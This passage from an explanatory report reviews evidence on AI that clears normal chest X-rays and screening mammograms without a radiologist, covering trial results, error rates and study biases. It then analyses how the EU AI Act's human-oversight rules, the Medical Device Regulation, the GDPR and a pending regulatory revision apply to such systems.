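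Vasilev and colleagues report an average sensitivity of 97.8% and an average specificity of 94.8% across the 11 studies in their review. They estimate that AI could clear 42% of films and conclude that such systems "are ready to be implemented in clinical practice". However, they rate the certainty of the evidence as low and the risk of bias as high in nearly half of the studies. Only two studies were prospective, meaning that the researchers collected results on new films as they came in.

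The averages are unreliable because, for some studies, the column for the share of all films cleared gives the share of normal films cleared. The first Danish study is listed as 28% instead of about 8%, and the Dutch study as 53% instead of 19%. The Dutch study's sensitivity is also listed as 92%, but that figure is the share of normal films that the AI recognised at its default threshold.

The pooled specificity is also much higher than nearly all of the hospital studies found. One of the studies that raise it was led by Vasilev in Moscow, where AI cleared 55% of 575,549 screening films. The review lists no false alarms among that study's 315,201 normal films and only 290 misses among its 260,348 abnormal ones. No other study in the review does as well on both measures. This may be because the researchers counted every flagged film as abnormal, in which case the specificity of 100% does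 not measure the AI's accuracy.

The other prospective study, from a hospital in Singapore, had results closer to those of the remaining studies. On 20,944 films, the AI had a sensitivity of 97.6% and a specificity of 69%, and about 5% of the films it classified as normal were abnormal. The AI did unusually well in the East Kent study, with a sensitivity of 99.4% and a specificity of 79%, which suggests that the usual trade-off between the two can improve. The same product had a sensitivity of only 96.9% in the study by Kumar and colleagues, but there were so few abnormal films that chance could explain much of the difference.

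### What past films cannot show

Most of these studies measured whether the AI agreed with radiologists, not whether the patient was actually free of disease. If a tumour is too faint for the radiologists to see, the study counts the film as normal and scores the AI as correct for calling it normal. Later scans and cancer diagnoses would reveal some of these errors, but the studies made little use of them.

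The problem is greater when researchers review only disagreements. Oxipit (2022) announced that ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8% in Oulu and missed nothing critical. Schalekamp and colleagues object that this result was biased because software sorted the original reports and experts reviewed only the films on which the AI disagreed with those reports. Reviewers can then decide that some of the AI's apparent misses weren't misses, but they can't find new ones, because nobody re-reads a film that both the AI and the original reporter called normal. The same objection applies to the Birmingham study and the five-site silent trial. Their serious-miss rates are good estimates of how often clinicians would have caught something serious that the AI missed, but they leave out anything that both missed.

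Studies of old films also can't show how people would behave. A GP who receives a normal report within seconds might stop investigating a persistent cough, or might trust the report less because no radiologist wrote it. Radiologists might use the time saved to read difficult films more carefully, or managers might give them more films. Kale wants trials that compare AI-only reporting with AI assistance and ordinary reporting, and that track patient outcomes.

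A trial of a different use of AI shows why good accuracy isn't enough. In the LungIMPACT trial, AI prioritised suspicious chest X-rays at five NHS trusts so that radiologists could read them sooner, but patients did not receive a lung cancer diagnosis significantly faster, according to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial. The trial left the rest of the care pathway unchanged, and delays there may have mattered more. AI-only normal reporting could have the same problem if its main promised benefit is faster diagnosis for patients whose X-rays the AI doesn't clear.

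A trial of AI-only reporting could randomly assign the films that an AI clears to an immediate normal report or to a radiologist who doesn't know the AI's result, then look for serious diagnoses over the following year or two. Suppose the AI's reports delayed two serious diagnoses per 1,000 cleared films and the radiologists' reports delayed one. The trial would need about 47,000 cleared films to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the AI cleared a fifth of all films, it would need to read about 235,000 films, fewer than are taken in England in two weeks.

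## What breast screening shows about removing human reads

The chest X-ray studies rarely followed patients long enough to find out what the AI and the radiologists had both missed. Breast screening is better suited to detecting such misses because it looks for one disease in women who return every two or three years, and programmes can count the cancers that appear in between. Its studies are also larger, but they cover three uses of AI, in which it supports the usual two readers, replaces one of them, or reports some mammograms without a human read. Only the third use is autonomous normal reporting, and it has the least evidence.

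### Cancers that appear between screenings

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, usually because the woman has developed symptoms. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* puts interval cancers at around 30% of all cancers in screened women. They tend to be aggressive, with a relatively poor prognosis.

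The number of cancers found at screening doesn't measure how many the readers missed. It can also rise through overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have harmed the woman. If a new way of reading catches dangerous cancers earlier, fewer of them should turn up as interval cancers. In Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, Kristina Lång, who led the largest randomised trial of AI in screening, calls the interval cancer rate "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality".

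An AI can get better at finding the cancers that radiologists already find without getting better at finding the others. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a commercial product. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older one. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds.

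Many interval cancers do not result from a reader's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later developed an interval cancer, and saw signs of cancer in only 37 (31%). The other tumours may have grown after the screening or been invisible on a mammogram. Researchers also have to wait about two years for interval cancer results, and a slow-growing cancer that readers miss may not appear until the next screening.

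### AI supporting two readers

The largest study of AI in breast screening is PRAIM, which took place in Germany's national programme, where double reading is standard. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report on 463,094 women at 12 sites, of whom they analysed 461,818. The software, from the Berlin company Vara, tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal in the worklist. It also had a "safety net", which appeared only if a radiologist cleared an examination that the AI had rated highly suspicious. It then marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

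With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3). The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. It probably accounts for most of the increase in detection, although the second reader might have found some of those cancers anyway.

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and some used it for examinations tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the rest. This put more of the cancers in the comparison group. Before correction, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, so more than half of the reported difference comes from the statistical adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues checked the adjustment in several ways, and the checks supported it,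 but the result still depends on it more than a randomised comparison would.

About 60% of the extra cancers, which numbered one per 1,000 women, were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Data on interval cancers would help show whether finding these early benefits women, but Eisemann and colleagues left that to a follow-up after two to three years. MedTech Dive notes that Vara funded the study, whose second author, Stefan Bunk, co-founded the company.

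### AI replacing one reader

Stronger evidence comes from MASAI, Lång's Swedish screening trial mentioned earlier, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in this group, which implies that nearly nine in ten women had one reader instead of two, but at least one radiologist still read every examination.

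The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. The other figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), which reports the trial's final results in the Lancet.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
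| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main purpose of the MASAI trial was to rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The best estimate was a fall of 12%, and the plausible range ran from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%. The trial therefore gives good evidence that most women can safely have one reader with AI instead of two without it. It doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers, because a fall of 12% could easily be due to chance.

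Screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the rest of these extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and finding them two years earlier may help. Others may have been overdiagnosed. The higher sensitivity doesn't rule this out, because it is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and an overdiagnosed cancer also raises that share. When these results came out, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported screening that had reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

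In ScreenTrustCAD, a study at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, two radiologists and an AI made by Lunit each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing the others' opinions. If any of the three flagged an examination, radiologists discussed it with access to the AI's results and decided whether to recall the woman. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) uses these results to work out what each combination of readers would have found. *One AI, one radiologist* (Nicholls) gives most of the recall figures.

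| First readers | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1,629 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1,556 |
| AI alone | 246 | 861 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 1,716 |

The AI alone would have missed 23 cancers that a radiologist flagged, while the two radiologists missed 19 that the AI flagged. The AI alone would also have led to about half as many recalls. But "AI alone" here covers only the first reading, since radiologists still discussed everything it flagged. Doctors investigated only women whom at least one reader had flagged, so the study can't show how many cancers the AI and both radiologists missed. Lunit helped fund the study.

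The hospital replaced one of its two readers with the AI in June 2023. Nicholls reports that cancer detection has since risen by 12.2% and recalls have fallen by 26%, and that radiologists no longer work evenings and weekends to clear the queue. The department is now looking into AI-only reading.

The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, changed its routine screening even earlier, in November 2021. For low-risk examinations, the AI is the first reader and a radiologist is the second. Two radiologists read the others with AI support. Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, found that the detection rate rose from 0.70% to 0.82% after the change, recalls fell from 3.09% to 2.46%, and radiologists did a third fewer readings. The rise in detection is hard to interpret because women screened with AI had gone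 a median of 993 days since their last screening, compared with 845 before the change, so their tumours had had about five months longer to grow.

British researchers have simulated the same step with Google's AI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services and estimated that replacing the second reader would cut reading time by 32% and find 17.7% more cancers. The AI also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. When the team ran it on new mammograms at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care, its scores had shifted, so the team had to reset the threshold. A shift like this would be more dangerous under AI-only reporting, where no human reads the mammogram.

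### AI reporting with no reader

The closest prospective test of AI-only reporting is AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, described in OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Each of 31,301 women's examinations went through both ordinary double reading and an AI-based process. In the AI-based process, the AI labelled low-risk examinations normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

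The AI labelled 19,917 examinations (64%) normal. The AI process found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for ordinary double reading. However, recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, and this increase exceeded the trial's limit for calling the two equivalent.

The extra cancers came from the examinations that radiologists still read with AI support, not from leaving the others unread. Ordinary readers found 11 cancers among the examinations the AI had labelled normal. Nine were in tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography that fewer than half of the women had. A programme that kept AI support for riskier examinations and had one radiologist read the others might also find many of those 11 cancers. It would save less time than AI-only reporting, but it is a fairer comparison for it than the old system of two readers without AI.

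Every woman in the Córdoba trial also had ordinary double reading, so none depended on the AI's label, and the trial couldn't measure how many interval cancers would occur under AI-only reporting. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers want further studies of the legal and safety questions and of how well AI works in tomosynthesis.

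Three other sources give similar counts. Vara's AI scored every examination in PRAIM, including those in the comparison group, so Eisemann and colleagues could count the cancers among examinations it considered normal. In *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026), the head of the Copenhagen-area programme gives the number of cancers that the single radiologist found in low-risk examinations. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* is a simulation on Norwegian screening data.

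| Source | Examinations the AI could report alone | Cancers radiologists found among them | Cancers per 10,000 of those examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisemann and colleagues, Germany | 262,055 (57%) | 45 | 1.7 |
| Vejborg, Denmark | 53,438 (67%) | 14 | 2.6 |
| *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, Norway | 55,150 (55%) | 15 | 2.7 |
| OncoDaily, Spain | 19,917 (64%) | 11 | 5.5 |

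These rates are much lower than the 15 to 25 serious misses per 10,000 cleared films in the two largest chest X-ray studies. Screening mammography is an easier task because there is one disease to rule out and nearly all the women are healthy. The AI also clears more than half of all examinations, whereas ChestLink cleared about a tenth of the films within its scope in Birmingham.

Some of the misses may be avoidable. All 14 of the Danish cancers were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram, which the radiologist could see but the AI could not. Vara's software uses earlier mammograms when they are available, which may partly explain its lower rate.

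If nobody had read the 262,055 examinations tagged normal in the German data, screening would have missed 45 of the 2,881 cancers it found. About 3,000 women without cancer would have avoided a recall, and radiologists would have done about 524,000 fewer readings. Radiologists using the software spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal, so this would have saved about 5,700 hours, or 126 hours for each missed cancer. Removing 57% of the readings would save only about 43% of the time, because examinations without the tag took longer, an average of 67 seconds.

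Two attentive readers would probably find more than 45 cancers. In the AI group, where at least one radiologist used Vara's software, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal. In the comparison group, they found 25 among 107,164, almost twice the rate. Chance could just about explain the difference, and so could the way radiologists chose their software, but automation bias would have the same effect. At the comparison group's rate, radiologists would have found about 61 cancers among all the tagged examinations.

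In an earlier Danish simulation, AI was far more useful for clearing low-risk examinations than for reading every examination alone. The simulation is informative because it included interval cancers. Vejborg's team applied AI to the past mammograms of 114,421 women whom they had followed for two years. AI alone read the lowest-risk examinations, two radiologists read most of the others, and women with the highest scores went straight to recall. Sensitivity was 69.7%, compared with 70.8% for radiologists, a difference of about 12 cancers out of 1,118. False alarms fell by a quarter. When AI read every examination alone, with its threshold set to match the radiologists' sensitivity, false alarms rose from 2,107 to 5,825.

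### Vara's European certification

On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced that it had received a CE mark for AI-only reporting of screening mammograms, the first such approval anywhere for breast AI. The certificate is Class IIb, like ChestLink's. The AI may report examinations without a radiologist if it classifies them as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist must read every other examination. The certificate covers organised population screening but not women with symptoms or diagnostic work, in which cancer is more common.

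"At least one" allows a single human reader, where many European programmes now use two. In October 2025, Vara (2025) had already received a certificate for its AI to act as an independent second reader. A programme that used both permissions could have no human read most women's examinations and only one read the rest. If the AI cleared 57% of examinations, as in PRAIM, radiologists would do about 78% fewer initial readings. This goes well beyond what was tested in Germany and Spain, where two radiologists read every examination the AI didn't clear.

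Vara attributes the certification largely to a monitoring system that can return a site to full human reading, and it calls PRAIM "an important evidence base". The Next Web points out that PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading, and that Vara hasn't named the body that assessed its product. Vara says PRAIM made the 2025 certificate possible, but the AI never replaced a second reader in that study either.

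Vara therefore can't credit AI-only reporting with PRAIM's 17.6% increase in cancer detection. Two radiologists read every examination in that study, and the gain probably came mostly from the safety net. When Eisemann and colleagues simulated leaving the examinations tagged normal unread, detection was still 16.7% higher than in the comparison group and recalls were 15% lower. But the simulation assumed that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they had before, and removing the easy cases might change how well they read.

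PRAIM is relevant despite the mismatch. Researchers need people to read the examinations an AI clears to learn which cancers it would miss. In PRAIM, two radiologists read each of more than a quarter of a million such examinations. Without those reads, researchers would have to wait for the missed cancers to appear. PRAIM's count of these cancers is the best public evidence on the risk of Vara's product, provided that hospitals use a similar version and threshold. Vara updated its AI models three times during the study, so a programme should ask for the same count for the version it would buy.

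Vara's approach has also done well on past mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports a test in which the AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% against 87.2% and a specificity of 91.3% against 93.4%. When the AI cleared the normal examinations and helped radiologists with the others, sensitivity was 89.8% and specificity 94.4%, both higher than the radiologists achieved alone. Screening had found all the cancers in the test, so the test can't show how the approach would affect interval cancers.

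A randomised trial may never settle that question. If all 45 cancers in the German count had later appeared as interval cancers, they would have added about 0.1 per 1,000 women, or 6% of the rate in MASAI's comparison group. A trial would need roughly three million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small. A trial the size of MASAI could still rule out a much larger harm, which would be worth doing before a country ended human reading of half its mammograms.

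No national programme was using AI-only reporting when Vara announced its certificate. Vara wrote that programmes "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow", and any rollout depends on each country's guidelines. The Danish region and the Stockholm hospital both still have at least one radiologist read every woman's mammogram. Nordic Life Science's *AI* reports that several other Swedish regions use AI-supported mammography, which also isn't AI-only reporting. Vara says that more than half of Germany's national programme runs on its software, but the programme would probably have to change its rules before adopting AI-only reporting, because it follows a binding national guideline and has two radiologists read every examination.

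## What European law requires of human oversight

A CE mark lets Vara and Oxipit sell AI that reports some scans alone, but hospitals that use it must also follow European laws on AI, patient data and radiation. The EU's AI Act has the fullest rules on human oversight, but they aren't due to apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. A pending revision of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) could remove them before then.

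The Act places these duties on "high-risk" systems. Software that is itself a medical device is high-risk if an independent assessor, known as a notified body, has to certify it before sale. That includes ChestLink and Vara's mammography software, both in Class IIb. In the Act's terms, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

### Article 14, clause by clause

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as it has stood since July 2026. Article 14 mostly concerns what the provider must build.

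Under Article 14(1), the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Even thorough testing before sale is therefore not enough. The overseers must be "natural persons", the legal term for human beings, so other software can't oversee the system in their place.

Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Providers have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. For software that clears screening mammograms, misuse might include using it for women who have already found a lump.

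Under Article 14(3), oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build measures into the product, such as a stop control, or specify measures for the hospital to carry out, such as regular audits. Article 13 requires the provider to describe these measures in the instructions.

Article 14(4) lists five things overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table compares a radiologist who reads every film with a consultant who oversees AI-only reporting and reads only a sample.

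| Overseers must be able to | Radiologist who reads every film | Consultant who reads a sample |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the AI's limits and detect problems | Sees each case, but perhaps not the overall error rate | Sees the error rate, but few of the errors |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | May follow a false "normal" | May relax after months of good audits |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Can compare it with the image | Can do so only for films in the sample |
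| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Before the report goes out | Usually afterwards, if someone raises a doubt |
| (e) Stop the system | Only if the hospital gives them the authority | Yes, if this is part of the job |

A radiologist with a busy worklist may have no way to stop the AI, and the consultant will never see most of the films, so neither does well on every point.

The clause on automation bias requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency, and the experiments described earlier give little reason to think that awareness prevents it. A provider might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual. Article 14(1) is more demanding because it requires the oversight to be effective. An authority enforcing it could reasonably ask for evidence that clinicians using the product catch its mistakes.

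Article 14(5) applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

### What the hospital has to do

Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They don't have to be doctors, but someone overseeing chest X-ray reports needs to be able to recognise a wrong one, which probably means a radiologist or a reporting radiographer. A consultant named as the overseer would lack support if they had no time to read the audits, and would lack authority if they had to ask a manager before switching the AI off.

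The hospital must also use the AI according to its instructions and monitor how it works. To the extent that the hospital controls the input, it must make sure that the images suit the AI's purpose, so it couldn't send children's scans to a product meant for adults. If the hospital has reason to think that the AI presents a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend its use of the AI and inform the provider and the authorities.

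Hospitals can decide how to organise their staff to carry out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated, but they can't replace those measures with their own. If the provider's instructions call for a radiologist to approve every report, for example, a hospital can't decide on its own to do a monthly audit instead.

The hospital must also keep any automatically generated AI logs it controls for at least six months, or longer if the product's purpose requires it. Six months would be too short for breast screening, because a cancer that the AI missed may not be found for two years or more.

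The Act doesn't clearly require hospitals to tell patients when they use AI in their care. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when high-risk AI makes or helps make decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in a separate annex, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device isn't covered.

### Does a person have to see every report?

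Article 14 of the EU AI Act can be read in two ways. On one reading, a person must review every case, because someone has to be able to override each output. On the other, overseeing the system as a whole is enough if that oversight is proportionate to the risk and to the AI's autonomy.

The case for reviewing every report rests mainly on Article 14(4)(d), which requires that overseers be able to override the AI "in any particular situation". Suppose the AI clears 283 films, three of them wrongly, and a consultant may open and correct any of them. The consultant has no reason to open those three, so the power to override doesn't help those patients. Oversight is also supposed to prevent harm to health, and the main harm here is a missed finding in an individual patient. Someone who looks only at error rates will usually learn of it too late, if at all. The hospital in Leiden seems to favour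 this interpretation, since it understands the AI Act and Dutch law to require a physician to validate the result.

Supporters of system-level oversight can reply that Article 14(4) is about what overseers are "enabled" to do. Overseers must be able to override an output, but the clause does not require them to consider doing so for every output. They must also be able to "reverse" an output, which they could do after the report has gone out, for example when a GP asks for a radiologist's opinion.

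Other parts of the Act support them too. Its definition of AI systems includes decisions among their outputs, and Article 26(11) refers to high-risk systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions". Lawmakers evidently expected some high-risk systems to make decisions. They wrote specific rules where they wanted people to confirm each result, as in Article 14(5). Article 26(10) also bars police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a biometric match from recorded footage. The Act has no equivalent rule for medical scans.

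This argument from the biometric rules is good but not conclusive, because Article 14(5) adds its two-person check to the ordinary oversight measures. A lawyer could therefore argue that a check by one person is the normal minimum. But if lawmakers had meant that, they would probably have listed a one-person check in Article 14(4), which sets out what overseers need.

Both sides can appeal to proportionality. Oversight has to match the AI's autonomy, so AI that reports alone needs more of it than AI that only advises. A defender of per-case review might say it would be odd to respond to greater autonomy by removing the clinician. But more oversight could mean larger audits and staff who can stop the system within hours. The risk also differs between products. Researchers have found far fewer serious misses among cleared mammograms than among cleared chest X-rays, so an authority could accept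 system-level oversight for mammograms and still reject it for chest X-rays.

On balance, system-level oversight fits the wording better, but it would still be a substantial duty. A hospital that never re-read any cleared films couldn't detect most missed findings, so it would struggle to meet Article 14(4)(a). Hospitals would need a competent person with time set aside, regular samples of cleared films to re-read, a way to correct individual reports and the authority to stop the AI. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 14 means, and it is unlikely to do so before the duties apply.

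### Would Vara's monitoring be enough?

To show that its AI can safely report without a radiologist, Vara relies on a monitoring system that can return a site to full human reading. Whether this system provides the human oversight that Article 14 requires depends on how people use it.

Automatic reversion isn't human oversight, and when it triggers, someone still has to find out what happened. It may be a useful measure for a provider to build in, but the built-in measures that Article 14(3) allows are meant to let people oversee the system. Automatic reversion fits more naturally under Article 15, which requires high-risk AI to be robust and mentions "backup or fail-safe plans" as one way to achieve this.

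Reversion also applies only to later examinations, not to reports already issued. If a site screens 500 women a week, the AI clears 57% of them, and monitoring takes four weeks to detect a fault, the AI will have cleared about 1,140 women whose mammograms no radiologist has read. Someone then has to decide whether radiologists should read them all, a decision that falls under the power to reverse outputs in Article 14(4)(d).

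If only Vara's staff see the alerts, the company may be meeting its own duty to monitor its product after sale, but the hospital still has to assign overseers under Article 26. Vara's monitoring could be a large part of a lawful arrangement if trained hospital staff receive its results, understand them and can act on them, including by stopping the AI even when no alarm has gone off.

### Guidance and standards

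No EU guidance or technical standard appears to have settled whether a person must see each output. In its 2019 guidelines, the European Commission's expert group on AI distinguished human intervention in every decision from human monitoring of a system, and noted that the first is often neither possible nor desirable. The AI Act's preamble refers to these guidelines, which gives supporters of system-level oversight another argument, but the guidelines are not binding and were not written for radiology.

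The technical standards meant to turn the Act's general duties into detailed requirements are late. The preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) says that this delay, along with slow preparations by national authorities, made compliance more burdensome than expected. A standard could describe acceptable forms of oversight, and a company that followed it would have good grounds for saying it complied. But a standard can't change the Act, so a court could still decide that Article 14 requires more.

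The Commission also has to adopt more detailed rules by 2 August 2027. Under the new Article 2(13), these rules can limit some of the Act's duties where a product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission could limit Article 14 but not Article 26. It would need a good reason to limit Article 14 for medical devices, because the MDR does not explicitly require human oversight.

### What the MDR already requires

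The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since May 2021, and ChestLink and Vara's software received their CE marks under it. It requires manufacturers to define what a device is for, show with clinical evidence that it is safe and works, reduce its risks, monitor it after sale, and report serious incidents to the authorities.

Rule 11 of the MDR puts diagnostic software in Class IIa by default, and in Class IIb or III if a wrong decision could do more serious harm.

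The rule sets a product's class by how severe the harm could be, not how likely it is. Two chest X-ray products can be in the same class even though one helps a radiologist find tumours and the other reports without a radiologist, since a missed tumour could do the same harm either way. Removing the radiologist may make that harm more likely without making it worse. For some treatment devices, however, the MDR links class to autonomy. Automated defibrillators that determine whether to give a shock are in Class III, as are systems that measure a patient's condition and adjust the treatment automatically.

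Autonomy should still affect the assessment. If a manufacturer wants to sell AI for use without a radiologist, its clinical evidence and risk analysis have to cover that use. Evidence that radiologists do well with the AI's help wouldn't be enough. Outsiders may find it hard to check whether a notified body applied this requirement strictly, because the MDR requires a public summary of clinical evidence for Class III and implanted devices but not for Class IIb software.

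A CE mark also doesn't oblige any country to let its hospitals use a product on its own. EU countries organise their own health services, so Germany's screening guideline can still require two radiologists. For X-rays, CT and mammography, the EU's 2013 directive on radiation protection also requires a qualified practitioner to take clinical responsibility for each exposure, which includes responsibility for the clinical evaluation of the outcome. The more obvious interpretation is that someone must evaluate each patient's images, though a country could argue that a practitioner who oversees the AI meets the requirement.

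### Decisions made only by a machine

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way.

It is arguable whether a normal report has a significant effect on the patient. Most patients with a normal film are healthy, so the report changes little for them. But a normal report may end the investigation of someone with cancer, and in breast screening it is in effect a decision not to recall the woman. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities give decisions that affect access to health services as an example of a significant effect.

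In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. A hospital might argue that the GP makes the decision and the AI only supplies information, but the ruling seems to weaken that defence, since GPs presumably draw strongly on X-ray reports. The smoker's GP, who orders a CT scan despite a normal X-ray, is making a separate judgment, but a GP who just files the report may not be.

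Having a radiologist sign every report doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22 either. The same guidelines require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A radiologist who approved drafts without looking at the images, as in the Atlanta case, would not meet this requirement.

Under Article 22's three exceptions, an automated decision is lawful if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person gives explicit consent. If the decision uses health data, the hospital must also have either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, again with safeguards. Hospitals usually handle medical records on the legal ground that they need them to provide care, but that ground isn't sufficient for a fully automated decision.

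Relying on consent could use up much of the benefit. Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and ChestLink could clear between 3,450 and 4,600 of them. The hospital doesn't know in advance which X-rays those will be, so it would have to ask nearly everyone. At a minute per patient, asking would take staff about 380 hours a year, while the AI might save 170 to 310 hours of doctors' time. Those staff would probably cost less than radiologists, and a good leaflet or online form would take less time. But if 30% of patients refused, the AI could report only about 2,400 to 3,200 X-rays on its own.

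A national law would work better for a screening programme. It could authorise AI-only reports, require the programme to tell women about them and let any woman ask for a radiologist. It would also make clear whether such reports are lawful under the GDPR, though the law's drafters would still have to deal with the radiation rules.

### The delay and the pending revision

The AI Act's duties for medical devices were due to start on 2 August 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amendment that the European Parliament and the Council signed on 8 July 2026, moved the date to 2 August 2028. In *AI Act* (2026), a notice of its June vote, Parliament describes the changes as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions.

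The Act also largely exempts systems that are already on sale when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM. Similar updates would bring its product under the Act if they counted as significant changes. Otherwise, hospitals could keep using a product that had never had to meet Article 14.

Medical devices may end up exempt from these duties. Annex I of the AI Act divides product laws into two sections. Products under Section A laws, which include the MDR, must comply with both the AI Act and their own law. Only a few of the AI Act's articles apply directly to products under Section B laws, such as cars and aircraft, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them.

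Parliament first tried to make the change through the AI Act amendment itself. Its negotiating position of March 2026 would have moved every law in Section A, including the MDR, to Section B, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI*. Negotiators dropped this for medical devices, and the final text has only the narrower power in Article 2(13) to limit overlapping duties. But the European Commission had already proposed the same change in a separate bill to revise the MDR, its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). *Medical devices* (2026), from Parliament's research service, EPRS, confirms that the bill would also amend the AI Act's Annex I.

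| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2025 | The Commission proposes the MDR revision |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and the Council sign the AI Act amendment |
| 3 December 2026 | Parliament's public health committee votes on the MDR revision |
| 8 December 2026 | The Council adopts its position on the MDR revision |
| Early 2027 | Parliament aims to vote on its position |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's rules on overlapping duties |
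| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties start for medical devices, unless the revision removes them |

Parliament and the Council decide on the revision on an equal footing, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025), so it can become law only if both agree. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that Parliament's public health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. The Council adopted its own position on 8 December 2026, according to *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027. If Parliament and the Council agree in time, Articles 14 and 26 may never apply directly to AI that reports scans. If they take longer, the articles could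 apply for a while and then stop.

Supporters say that device makers shouldn't have to satisfy two overlapping laws. The Council of the EU's progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), records that several national delegations favour a single framework for medical devices that use AI. The industry agrees, and Olbrechts (2026), in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, wrote for the trade association MedTech Europe that Parliament's earlier position would leave room for innovation in digital health. The Commission expects the whole revision to save €3.3 billion a year, but that figure covers all medical devices and diagnostic tests, most of which don't use AI.

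The main public objection comes from the TÜV-Verband. On the day of the committee vote, it warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients, and it criticised the Council's position on similar grounds. Its members earn money from independent checks (TÜV Rheinland certified ChestLink), so it has an interest in keeping them. MedTech Europe's members have an equally clear interest in reducing them.

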